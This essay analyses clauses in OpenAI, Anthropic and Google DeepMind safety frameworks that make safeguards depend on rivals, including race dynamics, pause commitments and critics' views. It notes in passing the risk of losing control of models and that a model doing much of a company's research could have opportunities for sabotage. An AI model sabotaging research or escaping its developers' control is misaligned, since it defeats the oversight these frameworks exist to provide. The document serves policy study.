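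The earliest promise of this kind, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, predates the frameworks. The company committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not say who would judge a rival's values.

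In its Charter, OpenAI promises to show more restraint when a careful rival is ahead, whereas most later clauses let a developer show less when a rival is careless. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited this promise as one way the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

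### How Anthropic began to count its rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels and promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. The policy measured a model's danger against what people could already do without advanced AI, for example with search engines and textbooks. A model could move to a lower level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", so a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

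The policy had one exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. The exception would not have covered an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards.

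Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, set a much lower bar for weakening safeguards. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards. It reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the American government to regulate them. In 13 months Anthropic had gone from refusing to count rivals' models to treating them as a possible reason for weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

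METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the first version and published its own guidance a week later, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR asked developers to state which capabilities they could not yet handle safely, how they would test for those capabilities, what protections the capabilities required, and whether they were prepared to pause if the protections fell short. It also asked how they would avoid changing their policies in a rushed or opaque way. By that standard, a clause written in advance is better than an exception made under pressure, as long as outsiders can tell when the company uses it.

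### Safeguards that work only if others adopt them

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. The company wrote that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied", and described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

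Security against theft is a good example. Suppose three developers have equally capable models and a foreign spy agency wants to steal one. If only two have excellent security, the agency will steal from the third, and the other two will have spent a great deal without preventing the agency from getting the capability.

Anthropic's clauses allow it to weaken a commitment it had already made. Google DeepMind made part of its commitment conditional from the start, which is more candid but gives rivals less to rely on. If every developer waited for the others to adopt a safeguard, none would adopt it, which is the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt.

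### Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. It applies to three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it could create an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

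Section 4.3 is about marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what already exists, given the systems that others have released. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area of capability. It has to meet four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
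- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. Rigorous confirmation would be much harder in that case, because outsiders rarely know what safeguards a company applies to an unreleased model.

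OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides whether a rival's carelessness justifies weaker safeguards. That person is also responsible for keeping up with the rival. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them. The framework does not apply the four conditions to this judgement, so the group could accept a somewhat weaker safeguard because of a careless rival, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases,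 but may summarise or redact them.

Rivals have less influence on which models need safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, for example, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's new model can only affect how much protection OpenAI considers enough.

### How the clauses compare

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | What changes | Who decides | Is the public told? |
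|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival with compatible values is close to AGI | No fixed test; even odds within two years is an example | OpenAI stops competing and helps | Not stated; the parties agree on details | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor makes global catastrophe imminent | No fixed test | Restrictions may become much looser | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Yes, as far as possible |
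| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival reaches or nears a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | No fixed test | Required safeguards may fall | Not stated in the clause | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protections | No fixed test | It may not adopt some protocols | Not stated in the clause | Not promised |
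| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Required safeguards may fall, but must stay above the rival's | OpenAI's leaders; the board can reverse them | Yes |

Among the clauses that allow weaker safeguards, only Anthropic's 2023 exception requires the company to consult anyone outside it first, and only OpenAI's 2025 clause limits how far safeguards can fall. In its 2024 clause, Anthropic promises to campaign for regulation, which could raise the rival's safeguards, while OpenAI's promises concern only its own.

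### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C have equally capable models. A blocks 90% of dangerous requests, B blocks 70% and C blocks 40%. A and B have competitor-dependent clauses and use them as fully as they can. C has no framework and wants the commercial advantage of looser safeguards. It is content as long as its rivals block at least 10 percentage points more than it does.

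If the clauses allow A and B to match C, both fall to 40%. C has now lost its advantage, so it falls to 30%, and A and B follow. This continues until nobody blocks anything. The result depends on how far above C the other two have to stay:

| Rule for A and B | After their first cut | C's response | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match C | A and B at 40% | Falls to 30% | All at 0% |
| Stay 5 points above C | A and B at 45% | Falls to 35% | A and B at 5%, C at 0% |
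| Stay 10 points above C | A and B at 50% | Stays at 40% | A and B at 50%, C at 40% |

A "more protective" condition therefore stops the slide if the margin is at least as large as the advantage C wants. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum margin, so section 4.3 strictly requires only that its safeguards be better than the rival's by some amount. A sufficient margin stops A's cuts from causing further cuts by C, but it does not keep A at 90%.

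Underestimating a rival's safeguards reduces the margin. If A and B think C blocks 5 points less than it does, a rule of staying 10 points above C keeps them only 5 points above, and safeguards start to fall again. Such mistakes are likely because companies usually keep parts of their safeguards secret so that attackers cannot get around them. The requirement for rigorous confirmation therefore matters as much as the requirement to be more protective.

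If C also had a framework with such a clause, the decline would stop sooner, because C could not go below 40% until it had evidence that a rival had done so. With accurate information, all three would stay at 40% even if the rule were to match the least careful developer. These clauses are most dangerous when some competitors have made no promises.

### Why a check on overall risk may not help

OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent the slide if attackers can freely choose between models. When C blocks 40% of attackers, they all go to C and 60% succeed, so A and B can lower their own safeguards to 45% without helping anyone. If C then falls to 35%, C has raised the risk, and A and B can again follow without adding to it. If the cuts continue until C blocks nothing, every attacker succeeds, even though each cut by A and B met OpenAI's condition.

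The problem is that the comparison restarts after each cut. In 2023 Anthropic avoided this by leaving other companies' language models out of its baseline. A developer could also count its rivals' likely response as part of the effect of its own decision. Developer A would then have to ask whether its cut to 45% would lead C to cut further, as well as whether it would help attackers today. OpenAI's wording would allow this broader test but does not clearly require it.

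### Whether a lone holdout reduces any risk

Supporters of these clauses can argue that a company with strict safeguards pays for them and loses customers without making the public safer if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI makes a milder version of this argument, warning that a careless rival could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. An exception could also persuade more companies to publish frameworks, since a company may refuse to make a promise if it expects to be held to it even when keeping it does no good.

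The argument is strongest when every attacker can use the least protected model. Suppose instead that 50 out of 100 attackers use C and the other 50 use A, because they do not know about C or cannot get access to it. C blocks 40% of its attackers, so 30 succeed. If A blocks 90%, another 5 succeed, for a total of 35. If A lowers its safeguards and blocks only 50%, 25 of its attackers succeed and the total rises to 55. A's stronger safeguards therefore stop 20 more attackers, even though C's safeguards are weak.

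It is weaker still for accidents, because a careless rival does not make another company's accident any less likely. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with strong safeguards and a 10% chance without them. If C is careless and the others are careful, the total risk is

1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 14%.

If A and B become careless too, the risk rises to 1 − 0.90³, or about 27%. A and B can therefore hardly use marginal-risk reasoning to justify cutting safeguards against losing control of their own models. Section 4.3 does not distinguish between misuse and loss of control, though its condition about overall risk should rule out most cuts to loss-of-control safeguards.

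A developer that keeps strong safeguards after a rival lowers its own also shows that a company can sell a capable model with them. This makes it harder for the rival to tell regulators that such safeguards are impractical. If the government later forces the rival to withdraw its model, the developer's safeguards immediately become useful again.

Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival does could even discourage carelessness, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If C knew that A and B would weaken their safeguards in response, it would expect only a brief advantage from weakening its own and might keep them in place. But retaliation would harm the public as well as C. OpenAI's conditions also prevent it from retaliating when that would meaningfully increase the risk, so section 4.3 is a weak deterrent.

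### What the critics object to

Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organise the 2023 open letter for a pause, told the *Guardian* that September that many executives privately wanted to pause but were trapped in a race to the bottom, and that no company could pause alone. He was criticising voluntary restraint in general, before any of the 2024 and 2025 clauses existed. Like the clauses' defenders, he thought a company that held back alone would be in a weak position, but he concluded that governments should set safety standards for everyone. Anthropic's 2024 promise to campaign for regulation comes closest to meeting his objection.

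When OpenAI's clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. This describes the change but omits two limits on it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if the rival lacks comparable ones, and OpenAI's must still be better than the rival's.

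AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearer than the old one but too vague to be much of a commitment, because it generally did not say how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Section 4.3 is vague in the same way. Without a common measure of how well safeguards work, OpenAI and its critics could not settle a disagreement about whether it was still more protective than a rival.

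Mowshowitz objected to a different part of the revision, OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks. OpenAI had argued that the risks of persuasion needed a response from society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz answered that the need for a wider response did not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility. Removing a capability also takes it outside section 4.3, which applies only to tracked capabilities, so OpenAI can then weaken the corresponding safeguards without waiting for a rival or meeting the four conditions.

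### Where the clauses came from

The clauses rest on the same reasoning as the earlier research on races, but this does not prove that the research inspired them. Anyone who runs a company can see that a careless rival might gain an advantage. The phrase "race to the bottom", which both Anthropic and OpenAI use to explain their limits, was common in law and economics long before anybody applied it to AI.

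There is better evidence that the developers and METR influenced one another. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice on its 2023 policy and credited Paul Christiano with helping to develop the idea. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with Californian and European law, says its approach draws on METR's proposal. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which risks to track.

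OpenAI had therefore studied Anthropic's updated policy before it published section 4.3. In their clauses, both companies set similar triggers, appeal to the same idea of marginal risk and promise some public acknowledgement. It is plausible that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic, but it credits Anthropic only for the reports and could have arrived at the clause independently.

The link to the 2019 paper on cooperation is weaker. Its lead author, Amanda Askell, worked at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic before Anthropic wrote its first policy. But the Preparedness Framework cites neither that paper nor the 2013 race model, and OpenAI does not name the people who drafted section 4.3.

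### Whether OpenAI has replaced section 4.3

In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In its announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment. It gave no date and did not mention section 4.3.

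OpenAI had not published the new version by early December, so the April 2025 text still applies, including section 4.3. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a training run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

The delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, and released the model two days later. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not list them. OpenAI paused some of its work that summer and described stronger protections in separate announcements, including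 *Safety overview* (2026). Astra's release thus led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, whereas section 4.3 permits it to lower them.

The rewrite could keep the clause, tighten it or drop it. OpenAI's wider position has changed since 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act together, with government help, to make sure safety keeps pace with capabilities. If such an arrangement bound all the leading developers to the same minimum safeguards, OpenAI would have much less reason to keep an exception for careless rivals. Until then, section 4.3 lets it respond to a careless rival on its own.

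## Anthropic's 2026 commitments that depend on competitors

OpenAI added an exception to its framework for careless rivals. Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy around what one company can and cannot do alone. In the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 replaced that promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

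Anthropic's own plans are much less demanding than its recommendations. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the system won't make anyone, including people backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and report what it finds. It writes of the recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

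Anthropic publishes its plans as goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. In February, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify those dangers.

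### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said its earlier policy took no account of what rivals did, but the 2024 clause had let it weaken safeguards if a rival lacked them.

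When it announced version 3, Anthropic also assessed what the earlier policy had achieved. The policy had led its staff to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the company had put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish them.

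Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but in practice it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The American government had done little about AI safety.

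A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The old policy was also close to becoming more demanding. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's next threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. This fits Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to fix the policy before reaching the higher levels, but also the less generous explanation that the company gave up its promise just as it was about to become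 harder to keep.

### The three commitments in Appendix A

The table gives the commitments as they stood in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | Trigger | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Is delay included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
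| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

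Anthropic does not define clear evidence, strong evidence or a significant lead. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and will then have to use its judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decides how to interpret the policy.

When Anthropic is ahead, its commitment to delay lasts no longer than its lead. If it has a three-month lead and needs six months to make a strong argument that its model is safe, it has to delay for up to three months but may then continue without finishing the argument. In the 2013 race model, when all capabilities are public, the leader gives up its advantage for safety in much the same way without having promised anything. A real company might prefer to use its lead to win customers or get further ahead, and this commitment rules that out.

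The promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. To be 90% sure that three rivals with highly capable models are all careful, Anthropic would have to be about 97% sure of each, assuming they behave independently. The number of relevant rivals may also grow quickly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic might therefore need strong evidence about safeguards in China too within a year of the first highly capable model.

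The commitment to adopt rivals' better safeguards can apply at any time, because it does not depend on anyone having a highly capable model. It commits Anthropic to respond to rivals' safeguards as it hopes they will respond to its own in a race to the top. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice led them to join, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. But Anthropic has promised to copy a rival's safeguard only if doing so would cost it about as much as it costs the rival, or less. If a rival's monitoring added 20% to its computing costs and would add 40% to Anthropic's, the commitment would not apply.

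### Which models are highly capable

Both promises of delay depend on the definition of "highly capable". Anthropic uses the term for a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, which can happen in two ways. The first is that the company's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second also requires that automation be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling and that further acceleration look likely.

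Twice as fast means two years of progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produced a ninefold increase in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold does not cover a case in which AI does much of the research but the overall pace of progress stays the same. For example, AI assistance might double the pace just as other sources of progress diminish, leaving the total unchanged. Anthropic would not expect progress to accelerate in that case, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. This reasoning makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a model doing half of a company's research could still have many opportunities for sabotage, and neither promise of delay would cover it.

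### Cooperating only if others do

A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as it expects others to. This is the sensible strategy in a stag hunt for a player whose confidence in the others is above its trust threshold. Anthropic follows it fairly closely in Appendix A. It promises to be as careful as its competitors if it has strong evidence that they are careful, but does not promise to hold back if one of them may be careless.

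Unlike section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, Appendix A doesn't permit Anthropic to weaken a safeguard. If a rival blocks 95% of dangerous requests and Anthropic blocks 90%, Anthropic has to try to catch up, provided the cost is similar. If the rival then falls to 40%, nothing in the appendix allows Anthropic to lower its own rate. The appendix alone therefore cannot cause the downward slide in the earlier example with three developers.

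Careless rivals can still affect Anthropic's decisions through its Risk Reports. The company may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk from rivals' models, an argument it had ruled out in 2023. If it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must publish what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, how this affected its assessment, what good it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

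Two conditional cooperators can get stuck if each waits for proof that the other is careful. Anthropic tries to avoid this by providing evidence first, through its Risk Reports, and hoping that others do the same, but the evidence has to be convincing. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, even though Anthropic had given METR some unpublished material. Competitors see only the public version, so they have even less reason to be convinced.

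### When Anthropic has not promised to delay

For highly capable models, the commitments leave one combination uncovered:

| | All close competitors are clearly careful | Some close competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Delay promised | Delay promised |
| A competitor is close | Delay promised if Anthropic is less careful | No delay promised |

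The top row is the same in both columns because a clear lead means there are no close competitors. The promise for a clear lead also does not apply if Anthropic cannot tell whether it has one.

The race models suggest that the uncovered case is the most dangerous. In the 2013 model, a narrow lead leaves little room for safety, and in a stag hunt, a developer defects if it trusts its rival too little. The uncovered case may also be the most common. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to spend on safety. Companies also keep many of their safeguards and unreleased models secret, so a competitor's position will often be unknown.

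Appendix A also gives Anthropic little reason to look for better information. Anthropic has not promised to delay when it is unsure whether its rivals are far behind or careful, so finding out can only add to its obligations. An outside body that compared companies' progress and safeguards would make it harder to benefit from this uncertainty. Embedded evaluators might make this comparison if several companies admitted them and let them share their conclusions.

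### Whether Anthropic should stop alone

Anthropic can reply that it may still pause in the case its commitments don't cover. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, it said explicitly that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and by version 3.4 it said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Amodei has also written that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

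A company's freedom to pause is less useful to rivals than a promise to pause, because they cannot plan around it. Any company is free to pause, whether or not it has a safety policy. Anthropic's record is better evidence of whether it would pause, since it has used this freedom at least twice in 2026. It had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

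The training delay that Anthropic announced in November is the clearest example. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei's explanation of the training delay does not mention Appendix A. Anthropic thus held back when it had not promised to, even though rivals were within a few months of it.

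One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished the initial training of some models, so it could lose very little by using the same computing power to refine them. Outsiders cannot check this, but an embedded evaluator could see what the company was using its chips for.

Anthropic has also replied that stopping alone might do harm. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company argued that a pause by one developer would change which developer led without giving society time to decide what to do. A useful slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought this would be hard because developers can hide a training run much more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and any developer that secretly continued might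 take the lead.

Another reader of the same post illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if someone else does, and that Anthropic would win half the time if it stayed in the race. On these numbers, the overall chance of a good result is 70% if Anthropic continues and 60% if it stops, so it should continue.

This calculation assumes that Anthropic's departure would not change how its rivals behave. If they felt less pressure and took more care, their chance of success might rise from 60% to 75%, and Anthropic should then stop. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one developer almost stops capability research. But the model assumes that all developers are equally careful, so it leaves out what the world might lose if the most careful one dropped out. Whether Anthropic should stop depends on how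 much safer it is than its rivals and how much it makes them hurry, and nobody has measured either.

Anthropic might also keep its influence if it slowed down. Amodei accepts that a race to the top still works to some extent when the company leading on safety is not ahead in capability, though he thinks it works better when that company is ahead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes up this concession, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best safety practices are badly inadequate. If this is right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its good influence. Giving up frontier development altogether would be different, because its researchers would no longer have the most capable models to study.

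### How people received the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy in an interview with TIME in February 2026. He said that stopping Anthropic's training of models would not have helped anyone, and that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead. He denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Anthropic dropped its unconditional 2023 promise to pause training, but Appendix A still includes two conditional promises to delay. Many reports described the change as the end of a promise. PC Gamer, for example, quoted the 2023 promise and reported that it was gone.

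Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking its promise. The company can answer that it always described the policy as a living document and changed it openly. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, it is little better than a statement of current plans. Appendix A has the same weakness, because Anthropic's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

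In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post about the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz said that he took such documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expected a developer to change the threshold or find some way to ignore it. He expected a developer to act on an obvious danger even if the model had not technically crossed a threshold. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research twice since February, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. It gave reasons for both changes and admitted that the threshold had proved difficult to define, so the revisions are not evidence of bad faith, but they show how much the promises of delay depend on a definition that the company controls.

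The Centre for the Governance of AI was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow in practice. It welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worried most that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's rewritten framework will be a test of this once the company publishes it.

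### Whether any trigger has been met

As of early December 2026, Anthropic is not known to have declared that any of the three situations applied. Both promises of delay apply only if the company has a highly capable model, and it said in its August Risk Report that it did not have one. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its production systems and made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its models now scored too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company had a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it.

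The August finding may already be out of date. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. This resembles the second way of crossing the threshold, though he did not say that progress had doubled. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic decides before then that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than the models it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

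It is harder to tell whether the commitment to adopt better safeguards has applied. OpenAI's stricter monitoring in August may have triggered it, but Anthropic defended its own guardrails at the time, so it may not have considered the monitoring a significant improvement on them.

Appendix A does not require Anthropic to announce that one of the situations it describes applies. A Risk Report would show whether Anthropic thought it had a highly capable model, but not necessarily what it believed about its rivals. Anthropic has promised to publish its comparison with rivals only if it uses that comparison to justify going ahead when risk across the industry is high. If it delayed a model because it was in the lead, outsiders might see the delay without learning the reason.

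Several groups could find out more. An outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and omits information important to judging the risk. At least 200 employees see the full reports and can report violations, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Embedded evaluators could look at those decisions directly, but to judge whether Anthropic was in the lead, they would also need to know what its competitors had not released.
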